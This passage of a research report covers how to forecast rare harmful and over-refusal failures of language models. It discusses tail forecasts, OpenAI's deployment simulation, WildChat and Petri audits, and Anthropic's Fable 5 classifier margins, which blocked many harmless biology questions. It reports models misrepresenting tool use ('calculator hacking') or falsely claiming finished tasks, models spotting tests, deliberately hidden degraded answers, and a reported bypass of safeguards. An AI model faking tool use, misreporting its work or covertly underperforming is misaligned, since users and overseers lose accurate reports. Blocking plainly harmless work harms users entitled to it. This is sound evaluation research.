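If the steered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average of these weighted counts estimates e(x) for the original model. This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It requires access to the model's internals because the exact weights are calculated from the probabilities both models assign to every token.

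Other methods also aim to estimate rare failures from fewer samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights instead of steering it, and test their method on events as rare as one in a billion. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the model with a less safety-trained version, measure failures in the blends, where failures are common, and extrapolate to the safer model.

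Because the estimates take little compute, Angell and colleagues could measure how much wording matters. They had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's elicitation probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A measurement for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from users who ask the same thing in other ways.

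They then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings as a test set to forecast the worst-case risk in the other 70%, the deployment set. The forecasts were close, but the task was easy. The deployment set was only a little over twice the size of the test set, and because the split was random, nearly every original request had rewordings in both, so the test set could hardly have missed a whole kind of request.

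### When the test misses a kind of request

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse the errors in these forecasts. Chance affects which requests are in the test, and the usual way of fitting the line tends to make the forecast too high. If the tail is perfectly straight, the forecast for a deployment 100 times the size of the test would on average match the true value for a deployment 460 times the size of the test. A curved tail can make the forecast too high or too low. If deployment includes a rare, high-risk kind of request that the test lacks, the forecast can be too low by a much larger margin.

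Let ε be the share of requests that belong to the rare kind, m the size of the test and N the size of the deployment. The probability that the test contains none of them and the deployment contains at least one is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ].

Suppose one request in 100,000 is of the rare kind, the test has 1,000 requests and the deployment has a million. The chance that the test contains none of the rare kind is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.0%. The deployment should contain about ten, and the chance that it contains none is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%. The chance that the rare kind appears in the deployment but not in the test is therefore about 99%.

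If the model fails on 80% of these requests, there will be about eight failures, however safe the ordinary requests are. The ten highest test scores all come from ordinary requests, so the line describes only those. A more flexible curve doesn't help, because the test contains no rare requests. A test would need about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of including even one. To include ten, the number of points the line uses, it would need about a million, which is as many as the deployment itself.

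Forecasts can also fail badly on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven open models on user-written prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true value was 5 to 246 times the typical forecast. These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used. The experiment doesn't show whether the errors came from kinds of request missing from the test set or from curved tails.

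Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They tried this in a game where a model must keep a password secret and the most dangerous prompts are usually absent from the test. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, or the error itself by a factor of about 8. On the toxic prompts, their first attempts ruined the models' replies, but a gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The training needs examples of the rare kinds of request, so it offers little protection against kinds the developers haven't thought of.

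### Why searched prompts don't give frequencies

Adding prompts from automated search to the test set and refitting the line would break the third step of the forecast, even though search is good at finding rare kinds of request. That step treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the level reached by one request in 1,000, which is a fair estimate only if the 1,000 requests are a random sample. EVOREFUSE's 582 prompts, for instance, were selected by a search for refusals, so the highest score among them doesn't estimate the level reached by one in 582 requests from ordinary users.

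It is a mistake to select prompts by their results and then treat them as a sample of ordinary use. A model can still write the prompts, as in the work of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts apply to further prompts from the same generator.

A prompt found by search proves that a failure exists if the failure appears again in a fresh test. The retest is needed because selection inflates the first measurement. The prompt also gives developers an example to study and train on. But Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to come up in practice and can miss common ones by covering the wrong prompts. A failed search is therefore not good evidence that a model is safe.

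Estimating a frequency from searched prompts would require weights like those for responses:

estimated failure rate = average of [u(x)/s(x)] × f(x) over the tested prompts,

where u(x) is the probability that a user sends prompt x, s(x) is the probability that the search tests it, and f(x) is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. In this invented example, a search draws half of its 1,000 prompts at random from the rare kind and half at random from everything else.

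| Kind of request | Share of use | Share of search | Weight | Failures in 500 tries (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare kind | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.00002 | 400 |
| Everything else | 0.99999 | 0.5 | about 2 | 0 |

The unweighted failure rate is 40%. The weighted estimate is 400 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or eight failures per million requests. This estimate is precise only for the rare kind of request, because seeing no failures in 500 ordinary requests is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6% among ordinary requests.

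Real searches rarely meet the conditions for this calculation. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) note that weighting requires the exact probability of each input under the original distribution. No formula gives the probability that a user will type a particular sentence. For an evolutionary search, s(x) is also hard to calculate, because the prompts it tests depend on earlier results.

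The weights can also give misleading results if the search rarely tests some of the prompts that cause failures in ordinary use. Most runs will miss those prompts and produce an estimate that is too low, while an occasional run will include one with an enormous weight and produce one that is too high. If the search finds no failing input, the estimate will probably be zero, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out.

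Mixing in random requests limits how large the weights can get. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) does this for experiments on models' internals, drawing some samples from the target distribution and the rest from a search for failures. If half the prompts come from ordinary use, no weight can exceed 2. But failures that the search doesn't target turn up only about half as often as in a fully random test of the same size.

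A more practical approach is to use search to find a risky kind of request, then use random samples to estimate how common that kind is in real traffic and how often the model fails on it. Multiplying the two estimates gives the rate of these failures across all traffic. Rare requests are still hard to count. If one request in 100,000 is of the risky kind, and a classifier catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of other requests, it will flag about 1,010 requests in a million. Only ten of those are of the risky kind, so someone would have to check the flagged requests before using the count.

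## Do hard test prompts predict failures in real use?

Hard test prompts can help show which of two models fails more often, but they poorly predict how often either will fail in real use. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which compared such prompts with a replay of ordinary conversations and checked both against its models' behaviour after release.

### Replaying ordinary conversations

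Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the replay method, which OpenAI published in June 2026 and calls Deployment Simulation. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
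3. Have a judge, GPT-5 Thinking, label the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that kind.
4. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven of its 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine cover misconduct, such as lying about tool use. The study did not track over-refusal as a category.

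The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes. However, they fixed them after the model's release, because they had improved the simulation in the meantime. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The main alternative was Challenging Prompts, a group of test sets that OpenAI uses in its system cards and launch decisions. These prompts came from real use, where they had made earlier models misbehave, rather than from automated search. They cover nine of the content categories.

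### Simulation against hard prompts

Nine categories and three new models gave 27 cases in which a failure rate could rise or fall from one model to the next. The table shows how often each method predicted the direction correctly.

| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation right | Hard prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

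The simulation's advantage comes entirely from the 13 larger changes, a small sample. In five of them the simulation was right and the hard prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, a five-to-zero split in either direction would occur about 6% of the time. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and the hard prompts got two right.

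Three of the five cases concern extremism, where none of the four models gave an unsafe reply to the hard prompts. The researchers counted these ties as wrong predictions. The prompts had become too easy to distinguish the models, even though GPT-5.1's failure rate in real use was about 18 times GPT-5's.

Even when hard prompts predict every change correctly, they can mislead over a longer period. The figures for hate show this.

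| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies to hard prompts | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Unsafe replies per 100,000 in real use | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |

The hard prompts correctly predicted whether the failure rate in real use would rise or fall with each release. But GPT-5.4 looks about twice as safe as the original GPT-5 on these prompts, while its failure rate in real use was more than three times as high. One possible reason is that prompts chosen because older models failed on them become easier for newer models, while the test misses other prompts that cause failures.

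Scores on hard prompts also can't be compared between subjects, because each score depends on how difficult that subject's prompts are. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 16.9% of the hard prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. But in real use, failures involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence (110.2 and 13.7 per 100,000 replies).

For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line relating the three earlier models' scores on the hard prompts to their real failure rates, then used it to estimate GPT-5.4's rate. The simulation was more accurate than the line in six of the nine categories. For non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the hard prompts, and the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the true figure was 11.4.

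The simulation's average advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The researchers don't count this result as confirmation because they corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### Where the simulation fell short

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The tail forecasts by Jones and colleagues were often off by a factor of ten or more, but they concerned much rarer events. OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

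A simpler way to predict each failure rate is to assume it will be the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on average (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. So the simulation is most useful when a model's behaviour has changed a lot, which developers don't know in advance.

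The simulation's largest error was on "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have given 11.0, about a third of the real rate.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining difference from the real rates must come from the simulated environment, such as tools that respond differently. These differences in the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues say they have since fixed the part of the system they suspect was mainly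 responsible.

Replayed conversations have another advantage over many conventional tests because models rarely recognise them as tests. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests such as coding problems and staged opportunities to cheat. These included all 318 transcripts from a test of over-refusal by AI agents. If a model behaved differently when it noticed a test, the results would be misleading. But this can't easily explain the failures of the Challenging Prompts, which came from real users.

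### From harmful answers to over-refusal

These results don't include prompts from EVOREFUSE or ORFuzz. Those prompts probably predict real failure rates no better than OpenAI's hard prompts do, because both kinds are selected for causing failures and the searched ones are less like what users write. But the study didn't compare the two kinds, and over-refusal might be easier to predict than harmful compliance.

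OpenAI says its method could apply to any behaviour of a deployed model. Over-refusals may be common enough to count reliably. The earlier Anthropic classifier that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points would add about 380 refusals per 100,000 conversations, while the most common of the 20 misbehaviours occurred in 322 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. Deciding which refusals were mistakes would be harder, since people often disagree about this.

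Replaying single replies would also miss some of the ways refusals change users' behavior. Someone who gets a refusal may reword the request, give up or stop asking about the subject. The next model's simulation would then start from conversations that the previous model's refusals had already shaped.

### WildChat and Petri

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

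Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and a judge labelled the replies in 19 categories. The resulting estimates differed from the real rates by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. For the three models that Williams and colleagues examined, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. So public conversations that are two or three years old can give a rough idea of current failure rates.

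WildChat was less reliable for comparing models on a particular failure. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models in each category twice, once by WildChat rates and once by real rates. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

It did worst on six categories related to agentic work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. They also report an average error of only 3.6-fold across eight categories that include all six, so the two figures must come from different ways of averaging. The weakness is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and few resemble long tasks with tools.

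Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding that reasoning from the judge raised the average error in those eight categories from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

The researchers then compared WildChat with Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits. Petri generates artificial multi-turn conversations meant to bring out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or help with misuse. Fifteen models from four companies replied to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking flagged replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published chart of Petri scores. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order.

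This is encouraging evidence that artificial conversations can rank models much as ordinary ones do, but it is weaker evidence about real use because the comparison included no real failure rates. Both sets of scores also follow a similar trend over time, so the models' release dates alone may explain much of the agreement. Some points on the Petri chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll identified those models from the dates. Replacing the judge with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the WildChat ranking, but that doesn't rule out a bias shared by OpenAI's models.

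Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations for the agreement. WildChat may measure a general safety trait that also governs behaviour in high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on common faults, such as complying too readily or refusing at the wrong times, even though the tool targets rarer and more serious ones. They don't know which is right. If the second is, the ranking would be weak evidence about serious failures.

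A good overall ranking also wouldn't show where each model fails. Repeated grid maps ranked some Gemma models consistently but differed on which subjects those models were weak in. In RefusalBench, most models' ranks depended on which requests the researchers counted. Petri's scores can't be used as failure rates because they depend on how provocative its scenarios are.

### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

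Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, shows how refusal boundaries can behave in real use. It has two boundaries, one that the model learned in training and another that Anthropic set with safety classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers).

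When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the app told the user about the switch. Developers using the API, which connects other software to the model, got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback. The same classifier decision could therefore give one person a refusal and another a somewhat weaker answer.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the safety margin. Suppose a classifier rates the danger of each request from 0 to 10, and harmful requests normally score above 7. A cut-off of 7 would miss a harmful request disguised well enough to score 5. A cut-off of 4 would catch it, but would also block every harmless request that scored between 4 and 7. In signal detection terms, a wider margin lowers c without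 raising d′.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It intentionally blocked almost all biology queries, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while improving the classifier.

The model itself hardly ever refused harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports tests of both models without the extra safeguards used in production. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, and the harmless ones concern sensitive subjects. The claude.ai tests used that website's system prompt.

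| Model and setting | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, API | 0.01% | 96.94% |
| Fable 5, claude.ai | 0.59% | 99.54% |
| Fable 5.1, API | 0% | 94.67% |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 0.34% | 99.53% |

The system prompt made both models more cautious with both harmless and harmful requests, much as Gupta and Tanwisuth found for other models. Without the prompt, Fable 5.1 refused slightly fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 and handled fewer harmful ones safely.

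### How often users met the classifiers

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified blocks, so it isn't an over-refusal rate.

Outside testers triggered the classifiers much more often in some subjects, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index, and it refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.6% when Vals AI counted them as failures.

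Many of the blocked questions were plainly harmless. An anonymous tester's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
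| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same set-up, so the blocks almost certainly came from Fable 5's classifiers. The classifiers blocked school biology more often than virology, which the tester stresses, but with only 15 questions on each subject, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

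These results are compatible with Anthropic's overall rate of 5%. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the classifiers interrupted all of them, biology would add only 3 percentage points to that rate, even though a biology student would be interrupted in every biology session.

As one of its original safeguards, Anthropic made Fable 5 less effective at frontier AI development without telling the user. Willison (2026) describes the outcry in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, and the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the change to an ordinary fallback on 11 June. A judge looking for refusals would probably have labelled the deliberately weakened answers as compliance.

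### Moving the boundary after release

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended both models for all users and restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

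After the redeployment, Anthropic published the four categories into which its classifiers are meant to sort cybersecurity requests.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
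| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow |

The categories help to distinguish two complaints. Blocking a professional penetration tester is consistent with Anthropic's policy, even if the work is legitimate. If the classifier blocks someone who is debugging a program, the cause is either an error or the safety margin. A more accurate classifier would help the programmer but not the penetration tester. Any over-refusal rate for Fable 5 therefore depends on whether legitimate high-risk work is counted as harmless.

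On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards. It rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could answer many more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, which by then was Opus 5.

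Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate. The 85% figure alone can't show how much of the improvement came from telling requests apart better and how much from blocking fewer requests.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. In its cybersecurity safeguards, a probe reads the model's activations on all traffic, and a separate language model then examines whatever the probe flags. The outer boundary therefore also depends partly on the main model's internal state. The new safeguards let users look for vulnerabilities in source code but still block the same work on compiled programs, where Anthropic considers attackers more likely to benefit. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at hacking. It expected fewer mistaken blocks than at Fable 5's launch, but more than for Opus 5.

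Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, again with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The fallback rates for earlier versions may not apply to it, since Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. The boundary may also differ between users, since Anthropic considers signals of an account's trustworthiness for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

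### What the tests before release had foreseen

Anthropic knew before launch that Fable 5 would block many harmless requests. It had chosen to accept these blocks, and it warned users about them. Its standard over-refusal test could not have predicted how many there would be, because it left out the classifiers. The test's result of 0.59% or less was far too low as a forecast for biology requests in ordinary use. The launch figure of 5% did include the classifiers, but it was an average over all subjects, so it did not show that nearly all biology requests were blocked.

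July's extra blocks on coding requests came from a new classifier that Anthropic trained in response to Amazon's report and the government's order, so no test of the June system could have predicted them. A forecast of which requests a deployed system will refuse is valid only until the developer changes the safeguards.

Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran a test closer to OpenAI's simulation. It sampled real cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. The sample can't give a block rate for all uses, and people may bring different work to a stronger model. But unlike a set of prompts chosen for difficulty, it can be used to forecast the block rate for a known kind of real work, and Anthropic can check that forecast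 against Fable 5.1's own traffic.
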